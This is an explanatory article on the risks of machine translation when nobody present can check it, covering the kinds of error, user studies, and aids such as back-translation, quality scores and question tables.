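# Relying on machine translation that nobody present can check

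## When nobody present can read both languages

People now use machine translation in hospitals, police stations, asylum offices and courts, often with no translator involved. For example, an English-speaking nurse might be sending home a patient who reads only Vietnamese. The nurse types "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better" into a free translation website, prints the result and hands it over. If the software drops the "not", the patient receives an instruction to stop taking the tablets on feeling better. The nurse can't read the Vietnamese and so has no reason to suspect a mistake. The patient doesn't know what the instruction should be and has no reason to doubt it either, because the sentence is well formed and the advice is sensible for some medicines.

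The nurse's English sentence is the source text, and the Vietnamese sentence is the target text. For the nurse, this is an outbound translation, meaning one into a language the sender cannot read. In *Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopět*, Zouhar and Bojar (2019) note that Internet users quite often have to write in a language they barely know, and they present an interface they built for this task. An inbound translation is one into the user's own language, such as when the nurse uses the same website to read a letter from the patient's doctor in Hanoi. In both cases the nurse is a monolingual user, someone who relies on a translation but can judge text in only one of its two languages.

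A person who speaks five languages still can't check a translation unless they can read both of the languages involved. İlkılıç, Koponen and Nurminen (2026), in *Automatic translation in public services*, surveyed 449 Finnish public employees in the autumn of 2025. All but one spoke a second language, and nearly 98% knew English. Those who used machine translation mostly used it between languages they knew at least in part. But about 14% of the users listed translation from Finnish into Russian, and only six respondents reported any knowledge of Russian. Users listed Finnish into Russian about twice as often as Russian into Finnish, and the same was true of Ukrainian, so they seem to have needed to send information in these languages more often than to read it. The sample included many police officers and few health workers, and it does not represent the Finnish public sector as a whole.

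### What one text can and cannot reveal

Researchers have long divided translation quality into fluency and adequacy. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a 1993 paper that defined fluency as the "well-formedness" of the output in the target language, and adequacy as the extent to which the translation contains the meaning of the source. A reader can judge fluency largely from the translation alone. But adequacy is a relation between the source and the translation, as Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, so judging it requires both texts.

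Gain and colleagues list errors that may not be visible in the translated text. The software can omit something, reverse a relation, change a name or add information. It can also resolve an ambiguity in the source. Their example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which does not make clear whose proposal it was. A translation that makes it Mohan's adds a fact, and the reader has no sign that the original was ambiguous. Sometimes the target language forces such a choice. In Spanish, "my friend" has to become "mi amigo" or "mi amiga," which specifies the friend's gender whether or not the speaker meant to disclose it.

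Many errors are harmless. A critical error is one that could change a decision or cause harm. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) lists five kinds in its instructions for language models that detect errors: abusive or violent content, health and safety risks, names, negation, and numbers with their dates and units. Differences in style or punctuation do not count, nor do small rewordings that preserve the meaning. The nurse's missing "not" would count as both a negation error and a safety risk. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, relays a BBC interview with the medical translator Carol Bereuter, who found an AI translation that had changed the symbol for "micro" to "milli". This error makes a dose a thousand times too high but leaves the sentence grammatical.

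### Who sees what

The inbound reader can judge only from the translation, because they can't read the source even if they have a copy. They can notice clumsy wording or a statement that conflicts with something they already know, but they usually can't tell when something has been left out.

The sender of a machine translation is in one respect worse off than the recipient, because a sender who can't read the target language can't tell even gibberish from a good translation. Only the recipient can notice that something is odd, and they may attribute it to the sender's carelessness or not feel able to ask about it.

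In a translated conversation, each person knows what they wrote but sees only a translation of what the other person wrote. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) models conversation this way, with each user writing in one language. Replies can expose translation errors. If a doctor asks about chest pain and the answer concerns breakfast, the doctor can tell that something has gone wrong and ask again. But an error can go unnoticed if the reply is "yes", which fits almost any question.

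These positions roughly match an older division of uses into assimilation (getting the gist of foreign text), dissemination (sharing translated text with others) and communication (live exchange), which *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) discusses. The match is only rough because a company that disseminates a manual may well employ people who read the target language. The paper also notes that translation can now happen out of sight, which the older division does not cover. It can be one step in a longer task that a user gives a chatbot, or a website can show each visitor a translated page without labeling it, so readers who don't know the text is a translation have no reason to wonder about the original.

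### The software and the scale of its use

Two kinds of software do most machine translation: dedicated neural systems and general large language models. A dedicated system learns from many sentences paired with their translations. It represents the source text as numbers, then produces the translation piece by piece, favouring what is probable given the source and the words already produced. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns from far more text, most of it unrelated to translation, to predict how text continues, and it translates when asked. Users can also tell it who is speaking to whom and why, whereas a dedicated system typically accepts only a text and a pair of languages.

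That extra information helps. Haznitrama and Oh tested ten systems on 5,624 scenarios drawn from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, scoring each translation against a checklist of meaning, tone and social fit. Most of the large language models, but not the smallest, scored higher than the dedicated translation systems. On a harder subset, the language models met 36.4% of the criteria when simply told to translate, and 51.3% when given the setting, structured instructions and notes on the two cultures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists and judged the results, but was also one of the systems tested, so its own ranking should be treated with some caution. This affects the comparison between instructions less. However, few people in a hurry write a page of background before translating a sentence, and the nurse using the website has nowhere to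 enter it.

Both kinds of software favour probable wording, which tends to read well whether or not it is faithful. According to Colliander, François Yvon, a research director at the French research organisation CNRS, told the BBC that he doubts the technology can become fully reliable while it rests on probabilities. Bereuter complains that the output now sounds natural, which makes errors much harder to spot.

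According to Google's own figures, reported by Yao (2026) in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, more than a billion people a month ask Google for translation help. They translate about a trillion words a month, or up to a thousand words each. The total covers the Translate app, Google Search and two camera and screen tools, but no other providers. In the Finnish survey, 82% of users named Google Translate and about half named a chatbot, whereas only 10% had named a chatbot in a British survey the year before. The occupations in the two samples differ a good deal, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

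Nobody knows how many of these trillion words go to someone who cannot check them. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97% of users are not professional translators, which suggests that many cannot, though plenty of people who are not translators read both languages. According to Yao, about a third of those who use Google Translate on a phone do so to learn or practise a language.

### Four points at which an error can come to light

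Someone may catch a translation error because the output reads oddly, a person present knows both languages, a bilingual person reviews the record later, or the consequences reveal it.

Odd wording is the only sign of a bad translation that a monolingual reader can find in the text itself, and better software produces it less often. Readers do not always notice it even when it is there. In a museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors who knew no Spanish failed to identify even the clumsy translations from Spanish.

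A bilingual person on the spot is a much better safeguard, but a night ward or a roadside police stop seldom has one. İlkılıç and colleagues had one on their team. One of the three researchers knew neither Finnish nor Swedish and another knew no Swedish, so they ran the survey's written answers through two translation programs. Koponen, who reads all the languages involved, corrected the output before they analysed it together.

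A translation can be properly reviewed later only if both the source and the target text were recorded. A printed sheet preserves only one of them, and a phone passed across a counter may preserve neither. *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* (Vieira, 2024) reports a survey of more than 2,500 British professionals in health and social care, the law, the police and the emergency services, a third of whom had used machine translation at work. Its foreword describes the practice as having "largely gone unnoticed and unregulated", and employers who do not know that a translation took place will not send it for review. Vieira's summary of the same research in *Critical Language Barriers* adds that 58% of the users worked on personal devices and 72% had had no training.

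When people review all of a machine translation, they find many errors. Colliander reports that the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss nonprofit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 of its articles across ten language pairs. Its translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three out of four corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article.

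The error can then be noticed only through its consequences, which may be blamed on something else. If a mistranslation leads a patient to stop taking tablets, the patient may relapse and come back. But a relapse has many possible causes, and ward staff may think it most likely that the patient ignored the instructions. An official who finds that an applicant's two statements conflict may suspect a lie. To discover the error, someone has to suspect the translation, still have both texts, and find a person who can compare them.

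### Why known cases undercount errors

An error will never appear in any collection of cases if it reads well, passes between two monolingual people, leaves no record and does no visible harm. An error that does serious harm will also be missing if everyone blames the harm on something else. The known cases came to light because the translation read oddly, someone knew both languages, a record survived or the harm was visible. They are a small and skewed sample, probably with too many absurd mistranslations, which anybody can spot, and too many cases from court proceedings, where a record exists and a lawyer has a motive to examine it. The existence of undetected errors does not mean that errors are common. A hundred known cases could stand for two hundred errors or a hundred thousand, and calculating a rate would also require a count of the translations that went well.

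For *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings*, Čechovič, Komorníková and colleagues (2025) recorded volunteers talking over video in different languages while software translated their speech. Annotators then read 14 two-person conversations in revised English translation and marked each misunderstanding. They marked 222 in total, with some counted twice because two people annotated most of the conversations. They attributed 36.5% to translation errors and the rest to delays, technical faults and ordinary conversational misunderstandings. In 42.9% of all cases, the speakers showed no sign of having noticed.

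The 42.9% covers misunderstandings from all causes, so it is not the share of translation errors that go unnoticed. The translation model was also small and is now old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes. But the annotators relied on signs in the conversation, such as a speaker remarking on garbled output. They would probably have missed cases where the conversation ran smoothly and two people left with different ideas of what they had agreed.

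Users' own reports cannot fill the gap. In the Finnish survey, 88% agreed that machine translation had helped them reach their objective, and about 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could use it to overcome a language barrier. Those answers are some evidence for Finnish and English, which most respondents could read, but much weaker evidence for Russian or Arabic, because a sender who never learned of an error would give the same answer as one whose message arrived intact.

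Automatic scores, which developers use to compare systems, can also miss a mismatch between a translation and its source. Many grade a translation by comparing it with a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a widely used metric based on both the source and the reference. When they kept a good German-to-English translation but replaced its source with an unrelated sentence, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85. When they restored the source and replaced the reference instead, it fell to 0.43.

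## Why readers of one language miss translation errors

Translation software can produce a natural sentence with the wrong meaning because it builds each sentence piece by piece from what is probable. At each step, it estimates a probability for every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these estimates:

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

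Here x is the source text, y is the translation, y_t is the piece at position t, and y_<t is all the pieces before it. The bar means "given", and ∏ means "multiply the terms for every position".

Suppose software is translating the Spanish message "Marta no le ha devuelto las llaves a Elena", which means "Marta has not returned the keys to Elena". After "Marta has", it might give "not" a probability of 0.95 and "returned" a probability of 0.04 (these numbers are invented). It will nearly always write "not". But chatbots often pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities, so they occasionally pick an unlikely one. Software that always picks the most probable word will also go wrong if its estimates are wrong. Once the software has written "returned", that word affects the later choices. The most likely continuation is now "the keys to Elena", which gives "Marta has returned the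 keys to Elena." Only "returned" had a low probability, and the reader never sees that probability.

No term in the formula measures whether the translation covers the whole source. The probability of each word depends on both the source text and the English words so far, and those English words alone can make the next word almost certain. For example, anyone can guess that "to" may follow "returned the keys" without looking at the Spanish. Leaving out a word also removes a term from the product, and since no term can exceed 1, an incomplete translation can have a higher probability than a complete one.

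The software could also swap the two people and write "Elena has not returned the keys to Marta." All three English sentences are grammatical and believable. The correct one means that Marta still has the keys, but the other two mean that Elena has them. A reader who needs the keys and knows no Spanish will go to the wrong person after reading either mistranslation, because nothing in the English reveals the error.

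### Hallucinations

Researchers call some of these departures from the source hallucinations. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) traditionally defines them as output unfaithful to the source text, but widens the definition to include other failures to follow instructions, such as refusals or replies in the wrong language. The term covers small changes as well as completely invented text. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) has categories for altered negations, pronouns, numbers, dates and names, so both errors about the keys would probably qualify.

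Some hallucinations are easy to spot. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a substantial number repeat the same phrase over and over. Others are obvious only to someone who reads the target language. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) examines words that language models made up when translating into Irish, which an Irish speaker might notice but an English-speaking sender would not.

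Translation errors are more dangerous when they read fluently. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected difficult texts from volunteers who speak the languages concerned. One text was the question "What's your name?" in Sandawe, a language of Tanzania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated it into Arabic as "Have you seen the rabbit?" Another was a Hausa sentence about torrential rain, which GPT-5.4 Mini translated into English as "This rainy season, the rain falls in patches." The question about the rabbit might puzzle its reader, but patchy rain sounds plausible, so someone deciding whether to travel could draw the wrong conclusion.

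Users can't easily learn which sentences to be wary of. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations* identifies 2,178 English sentences that led to hallucinations when translated into Chinese. Only 5 to 19 of them also did so in each other target language, so experience with one language is a poor guide to another.

### What museum visitors noticed

Xiao and colleagues ran their experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. The researchers kept 452 of the 517 participants, leaving out those who did not finish or who did the task with someone else.

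Each visitor read four short Spanish messages with English translations. For each, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had picked the right picture. The first and last translations were correct and the middle two were wrong. Each visitor saw only one of three types of error:

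| Type of error | Meaning of the Spanish | English translation | Visitors who noticed this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error that did not affect the choice of picture | I looked at a string instrument in a display case | "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase." | Those with some or high proficiency in Spanish |
| Adequacy error that did not affect the choice | I went up to the third floor | "Take it to the third floor." | Only those with high proficiency |
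| Adequacy error that pointed to the wrong picture | There were several small screens | "There were several girls in glasses." | Only those with high proficiency |

The translated sentence mentioned girls because "chicas" can mean either "girls" or "small". The researchers used this sentence for both kinds of adequacy error and changed only the pictures. In one version, the correct picture showed screens displaying women in glasses, so the mistranslation still led visitors to the right answer. In the other, the correct picture showed ordinary screens and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses. Whether the error was harmless or misleading depended on what the reader had to decide.

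Misleading translations made visitors with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but had no significant effect on highly proficient visitors. Visitors who knew some Spanish could notice clumsy English and still be wrong about the screens.

Visitors rated their own Spanish, with 63 reporting none, 353 some and 36 high proficiency. Each of the three types of error was therefore seen by only about 21 people with no Spanish and about a dozen with high proficiency. People with no Spanish missed even the fluency errors, but a larger group might have noticed a few. The finding is still surprising, because English speakers who knew no Spanish could detect these errors when the researchers tested the materials beforehand. Perhaps some visitors assumed that the Spanish was as odd as the English.

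Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they couldn't assess them, not because they felt sure of them. Visitors who knew less Spanish were less confident in their choices. After visitors lost points because of a misleading translation, they were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help those who could not read the Spanish. The conclusion is plausible, but the task required a choice between two pictures. A visitor who doubted the translation still had to pick one, and following the translation was the best guess. The experiment shows that people will act on a translation they can't assess when they have to act, but it doesn't measure how many would have done so with a Spanish speaker present.

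Visitors also rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after clumsy English. Both lower averages differ significantly from 3.00, though not from each other. The drop is small, but suffering the effects of an error did make people somewhat warier. These visitors learned within seconds that they had chosen wrongly, whereas a nurse who hands over a mistranslated leaflet may never find out.

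The stakes were also low, and the task was short. People who volunteer for a study in a language museum probably read more carefully than most, though they might take still more care over a real medical leaflet. The errors were unrepresentative too. To get short sentences about the museum, the researchers used older models and sometimes tampered with the Spanish input. Half the translations each visitor saw were wrong, a far higher share than a current system would get wrong between English and Spanish.

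### Fluency and trust

Two members of that team, Martindale and Carpuat (2018), had studied trust in translations several years earlier in *Fluency Over Adequacy*. They expected a fluent but misleading translation to damage trust more than a clumsy one, because readers would believe it and then learn that it was wrong. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages. After each one, respondents rated their trust in that translation and in the system, then read a human translation and rated both again. For the fourth passage, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 a clumsy one and 28 a misleading one.

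The result was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the clumsy translation, then recovered with the next good one. The misleading translation did not significantly affect trust compared with the good one. Trust in the misleading passage itself was 3.00 before respondents saw the human version and 3.11 afterwards, even though the human version contradicted it.

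Many of them may never have noticed the contradiction. Martindale and Carpuat did not test whether respondents had understood the human translation, and respondents had nothing to lose by misreading it. The study also used only one example of each kind of error, and the clumsy one was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive respondents misunderstood it. They may have marked it down because it was useless, not just because it read badly. In the museum, where visitors lost points when a translation misled them, misleading translations did make them less willing to use the tool again. Together the two studies suggest that an adequacy error lowers trust only if the reader discovers it and it matters to them, whereas clumsy wording can lower trust immediately.

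### How people in translated chats deal with confusion

Replies that seem to make sense can also mislead people about whether a conversation is being translated correctly, as Robertson and Díaz (2022) found in *Understanding and Being Understood*. They arranged 19 chats through Google Translate in which one person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. The pairs played landlord and tenant, client and cleaner, or parent and nanny. Participants flagged confusing messages during the chat and reviewed a transcript afterwards, when the bilingual participants could compare the originals with the translations. Of 628 messages, 236 caused miscommunication or needed correcting.

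In one chat, the parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and training with an adrenaline injector. The Igbo speaker playing the nanny took the translation to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle them. The parent accepted this as a yes. In the interview, the nanny said he had understood everything, but changed his mind when he saw the transcript. Such unnoticed misunderstandings were rare in the study, but the researchers may have missed some because they relied on participants to bring them up.

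When people did notice a problem, they seldom tried to clear it up. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages where the recipient ignored the confusing part, 21 where they guessed and only 20 where they asked what it meant. If the reply was vague enough to fit, the sender often assumed the message had been understood. One Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, which came out as "I have a night time." The partner decided he must be available at night and moved on.

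Participants could usually tell the software was at fault when words came through untranslated or made no sense. But they tended to blame the other person when the mistranslation was in fluent English. A tenant asked in Igbo, "Please, when can you get someone to fix this ceiling?" The landlord received "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling" and was taken aback by the tenant's tone, even though he knew he was reading machine translation and had already seen it fail in the same chat.

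Rewording a message to make it understood can change its tone. One man whose partner did not understand him kept simplifying a request to clean a building until it became an order. He said in an interview that he would never normally speak to a cleaner like that.

### Whether better software helps

Machine translation has improved greatly since these chats took place in 2021. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest in which bilingual annotators score translations by software and by people. Although the organisers deliberately chose difficult texts, the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other systems in 14. The best systems still had trouble with unusual input, specialist terms and grammatical gender. Fluent but misleading translations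 were already uncommon a decade ago. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 among 43,911 translated passages from the 2016 contest, or about 1%.

The remaining errors can be hard to see. In the collection by Zouhar and colleagues, a Korean fruit seller addresses an elderly customer with a word that literally means "grandmother", which is polite in Korean. Most systems translated it as "Grandma". An English reader would conclude that the two were related, and the rest of the conversation, about the price of apples, would not correct that impression.

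Even people who know both languages can underestimate such errors. Zouhar and colleagues had 22 bilingual annotators score translations of 317 texts from the collection, first unaided and then with a note describing the specific error to look for. Without the notes, the human translations averaged 81.4 out of 100 and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.0. With the notes, the scores were 90.8 and 68.1, so the gap grew from about 4 points to 23. Some annotators had presumably overlooked the errors, while others may have thought them minor until they read the notes. The notes may also have favoured the human translations, because the same volunteers wrote both. The collection includes only texts that most of the systems shown to the volunteers had mistranslated, so it is a poor guide to how often errors occur in ordinary use.

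*From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines how leading language models translate Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, into English. The models were useful for first drafts, but their most important errors included omissions, additions, negation errors and confusion over who did what, as in the message about the keys. In *Translation in the Hands of Many*, Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) warn that chatbots sound confident even when they are wrong, which may make it harder for users to judge how far to trust them.

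Better software can reduce the number of translation errors that readers miss, even if they catch a smaller share of them. As an invented example, suppose an old system makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 sentences. Readers notice 12 because the wording is odd, and miss eight. A new system makes five, of which readers notice one and miss four. They now miss half as many errors per sentence, although they miss 80% of the errors instead of 40%. They also see one warning sign per 1,000 sentences instead of 12, which gives them less reason to be careful. If they respond by translating twice as much, they will miss as many errors as before.

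## Ways to check a translation without knowing the language

People who can't read a translation can use software to look for errors in it. They can translate it back into their own language, get a quality score, have doubtful words highlighted, have a chatbot assess it, compare answers to questions about the text, or try a second translation system. In experiments, several of these methods helped people decide which translations to use. But each method relies on software that also makes mistakes, and users can't resolve their doubts by reading the translation.

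### Translating it back

Back-translation needs only the original translation program. The user translates the output back into their own language, often with a single click, and compares the result with what they wrote. If a nurse writes "Do not stop taking the tablets" and it comes back as "Stop taking the tablets", the nurse knows that one of the two translations is wrong, but not which.

Translating the text back can also hide an error. Suppose a pharmacist types "Take once a day", and the program leaves "once" untranslated and writes "Tome once al día". In Spanish, "once" means eleven, so a customer would read this as an instruction to take eleven a day. The pharmacist then has the program translate the Spanish back into English. "Take eleven a day" would expose the mistake. But the program might write "Take once a day", because "once a day" is far more common than "eleven a day" in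 English medicine instructions and the word "once" is already there to copy. The pharmacist would then see the original words again and hand over the label.

This example is invented, but the problem is old. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) describes early research in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" was translated back into English perfectly.

A good translation can also look wrong when it is translated back into the original language. "Keep the wound dry" becomes "Mantenga la herida seca" in Spanish, which a patient would understand. But taken word for word, the Spanish could also mean "Keep the dry wound". If it comes back that way, the user may replace a good translation with a worse one.

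Seeing a translation turned back into their own language makes people more confident in it, even if the translation is no better. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to machine-translate questions and requests from web forms into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English until they were satisfied, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the translations. Average confidence was 4.15 with back-translation as the only aid and 3.61 with no aid. Average quality was 4.24 with back-translation and 4.17 with no aid, which is not a significant difference.

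Rewording sometimes helped. The Czech translation of "I teach my son English" contained the word for an Englishman, which one participant fixed by changing "English" to "English language". Another participant replaced "has expired" with "is out of date" and got a worse translation. Confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14). Most of the translations were good to begin with, so there was little room for any aid to improve them.

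### Scores and highlights

Quality-estimation software scores a translation against its source and shows the user a number or a label such as "good". It learns from translations that people have rated or corrected. But a single score doesn't show which words are wrong or how much harm they could do. "Take eleven a day" might score well because only one word is wrong. Oksanen cites a test in which even a strong scoring model missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites. Scores can be even less reliable for low-resource languages.

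*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared scores with back-translation. In the study, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Chinese versions by Google Translate. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient and said how confident they were, first without help and then with it. For 30 of them, the help was a score, given as a label for whether the translation preserved all, most or only some of the meaning. The other 35 saw a back-translation.

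The researchers measured confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident mistakes:

CWA = (1/N) ∑ s_i × c_i/5

N is the number of decisions, and c_i is the person's confidence in decision i, from 1 to 5. The sign s_i is +1 if the decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. Someone who makes one correct decision with confidence 5 and one mistake with confidence 2 scores (1 − 0.4)/2, or 0.3. With confidence 5 in both, they would score zero.

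The physicians' scores rose from 11.2% to 19.6% with quality labels. With back-translation they rose from 7.9% to 8.6%, which could easily be chance. Yet back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. For one mistranslated instruction about two antibiotics, 94% of the physicians who saw a back-translation correctly decided to withhold it, compared with 53% of those who saw a label. The labels were part of the problem, because bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate clinical risk, and the software gave two of these its best label and five its middle one.

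Back-translation may also have made the physicians more suspicious in general. Those who saw labels did better on the good translations, as one would expect if those with back-translations were rejecting too many. Both groups did poorly on some sentences. For an instruction to avoid aspirin and similar painkillers, only 31% of the physicians with back-translations and 23% of those with labels made the right decision.

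Error highlights are more specific than a score because they mark the words the software estimates to be wrong, sometimes with a colour for severity. In outbound translation, the user can't read those words. Highlighting "once" in the Spanish label would show the pharmacist where to look, but not that the word means eleven.

In a 2021 experiment, Zouhar and colleagues highlighted the English words that seemed to have caused problems in the translation. The highlights did not improve the translations, and average confidence was only 2.84 when they were the only aid. The software was poor at finding wrong words, so people often worried about the wrong part of the sentence.

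Highlights are easier to use in inbound translation, where they fall on words the reader knows. Han, Balepur and colleagues tested them with 45 people in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Participants heard French passages, read a machine translation of each sentence, and could give up points to have a professional retranslate any sentence. A separate program then answered a question using the resulting English text, and participants earned points if the answer was correct. They therefore did best by replacing only the sentences with errors that affected the answer.

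Highlights raised accuracy, but people relied on them too much and learned less about where the translation system tended to fail. They learned more from a transcript of the French produced by the same system. People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice. Those with only basic French struggled to improve, and tended to pay for more sentences as a precaution. The groups were small, with only four or five people with basic French receiving each kind of help. The highlighting software also worked from a correct transcript of the speech, which nobody would have in ordinary use.

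### Explanations and questions

A user can paste both texts into a chatbot and ask whether the translation is right. If a Spanish translation keeps the English word "once", a good answer would say that it means eleven in Spanish and suggest "una vez al día" instead. This is more help than a score or highlight gives. But the chatbot may also miss the error, or describe a nonexistent one just as clearly. A user who can't read the translation can't check the chatbot's explanation of it either.

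Question tables break the problem into smaller comparisons. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes how to generate them. A language model lists short facts stated in the source text, and another program discards any that the source contradicts. The language model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the source and once from a back-translation. For "Take once a day", one question might be "How often should the medicine be taken?" An answer of "once a day" from the source and "eleven a day" from the back-translation would reveal an error.

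Software can also turn the answers into a score by averaging how similar they are:

AskQE = (1/N) ∑ D(a_i, b_i)

Here N is the number of questions, a_i is the answer based on the source, b_i is the answer based on the back-translation, and D measures their similarity, for example by counting shared words. In a simulation without human users, Ki and colleagues used this score to accept or reject real biomedical translations. The resulting decisions matched those based on professional translators' error annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score that compared the source directly with its back-translation.

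Question tables share a weakness with back-translation, because translating the text back can hide an error. If "once" on the pharmacist's label comes back as "once", both answers are "once a day" and the table shows a match. Ki and colleagues assume that a high-quality system is unlikely to hide errors this way, and at worst will add new ones that make users too cautious. The method also misses anything that no question covers, and it had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

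The recipient can also answer questions about the translation. Doctors do something similar when they ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words. In *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026), 174 English speakers recorded requests that software translated into Portuguese. Portuguese speakers answered up to ten questions about each translation, and a bilingual person marked their answers and scored the translation as a whole. The senders, who knew no Portuguese, rated how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the translation and how likely they were to use it.

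The senders' average ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a five-point scale after they saw the results. The ratings correlated more strongly with the share of correct answers (0.63) than with the bilingual person's overall score (0.56). Since the senders saw both, this suggests which they found more persuasive, but not which is more accurate. In practice there would usually be no bilingual person to mark the answers, so the sender would have to translate them by machine. A detailed answer would then be much more informative than a "yes".

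### A second translation

Comparing two systems works best for translation into the reader's own language, because the reader understands both results. Someone who puts a Spanish message through two systems and gets "Marta has returned the keys to Elena" from one and "Marta has not returned the keys to Elena" from the other knows that at least one translation is wrong. Back-translation wouldn't help this reader, because it would turn the English back into Spanish, which they can't read.

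A pharmacist who can't read Spanish wouldn't know whether the difference between "Tome once al día" and "Tome una vez al día" mattered. Correct translations often differ in wording, so a user who can't read them will need software to compare them.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, compared machine translations of 15,493 Pali passages to find likely errors. Three language models translated each passage into English. Another model converted each translation into numbers representing its meaning, which were used to measure how much it differed from the other two. Reviewing the 20% that differed most would have caught an estimated 41% of the major errors, about twice as many as reviewing 20% at random. Also taking into account how unusual the Pali was raised the estimate to 61%.

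Comparing translations from several systems is useful for a scholar who has thousands of passages and can review some of them, but less useful for someone with one message to send. Agreement between the systems is weak evidence that a translation is correct if they all tend to make the same mistake.

Some people test the software instead of the translation. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes users of the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu trying out its translator on coded or unusual text whose meaning they already knew. A successful test shows that the system can handle that text, but the next message may contain something harder.

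### Which aids helped people judge Spanish

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compares these aids most directly. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and analysed answers from 72. Each participant read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. Participants then decided again with one of four aids.

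The researchers took human translations and used a language model to plant errors in most of them. Bilingual annotators judged ten to be safe, including five with minor errors, and ten to be unsafe. Each aid went to 18 people. In the table below, "rejected" means that participants asked for a bilingual review:

| Aid | Correct without aid | Correct with aid | Gain (percentage points) | Unsafe translations rejected with aid | Safe translations rejected with aid |
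|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 | 68.7% | 15.2% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 | 62.2% | 19.5% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 68.1% | 29.1% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 | 54.6% | 24.7% |

The paper mixes relative increases and percentage points when it reports gains in accuracy. The improvements of 18.7% for back-translation, 16.1% for question tables and 9.31% for explanations are relative to the accuracy without an aid. With back-translation, for example, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 71.6%, which is 11.3 percentage points, or 18.7% of the original 60.3%. The average improvement of 8.32% reported alongside them is in percentage points. The gain from highlights was not statistically significant.

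Question tables gave the highest accuracy, but the people who received them were also the most accurate beforehand. Back-translation raised accuracy slightly more, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. Confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.49 with question tables, from 0.19 to 0.39 with back-translation, from 0.23 to 0.35 with explanations and from 0.16 to 0.24 with highlights. The order of the lower three is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's standard errors seem to treat each group's 360 decisions as independent, although they came from 18 people judging the same 20 sentences.

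With every aid except explanations, participants were clearly better at recognising good translations than bad ones. Even with question tables, they would have shared almost a third of the unsafe translations. Explanations helped people catch nearly as many bad translations as question tables did, but also made them reject more good ones. Over-reliance, where participants switched from a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the aid, occurred in 13.3% of cases with explanations, 7.2% with back-translation and 7.8% with question tables. Participants still rated explanations as helpful as either of these.

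One reason may be that explanations and highlights give people a judgment of the translation, whereas back-translations and question tables give them two pieces of English to compare for themselves. One participant who received highlights complained that it was useless to mark Spanish words without saying what they meant.

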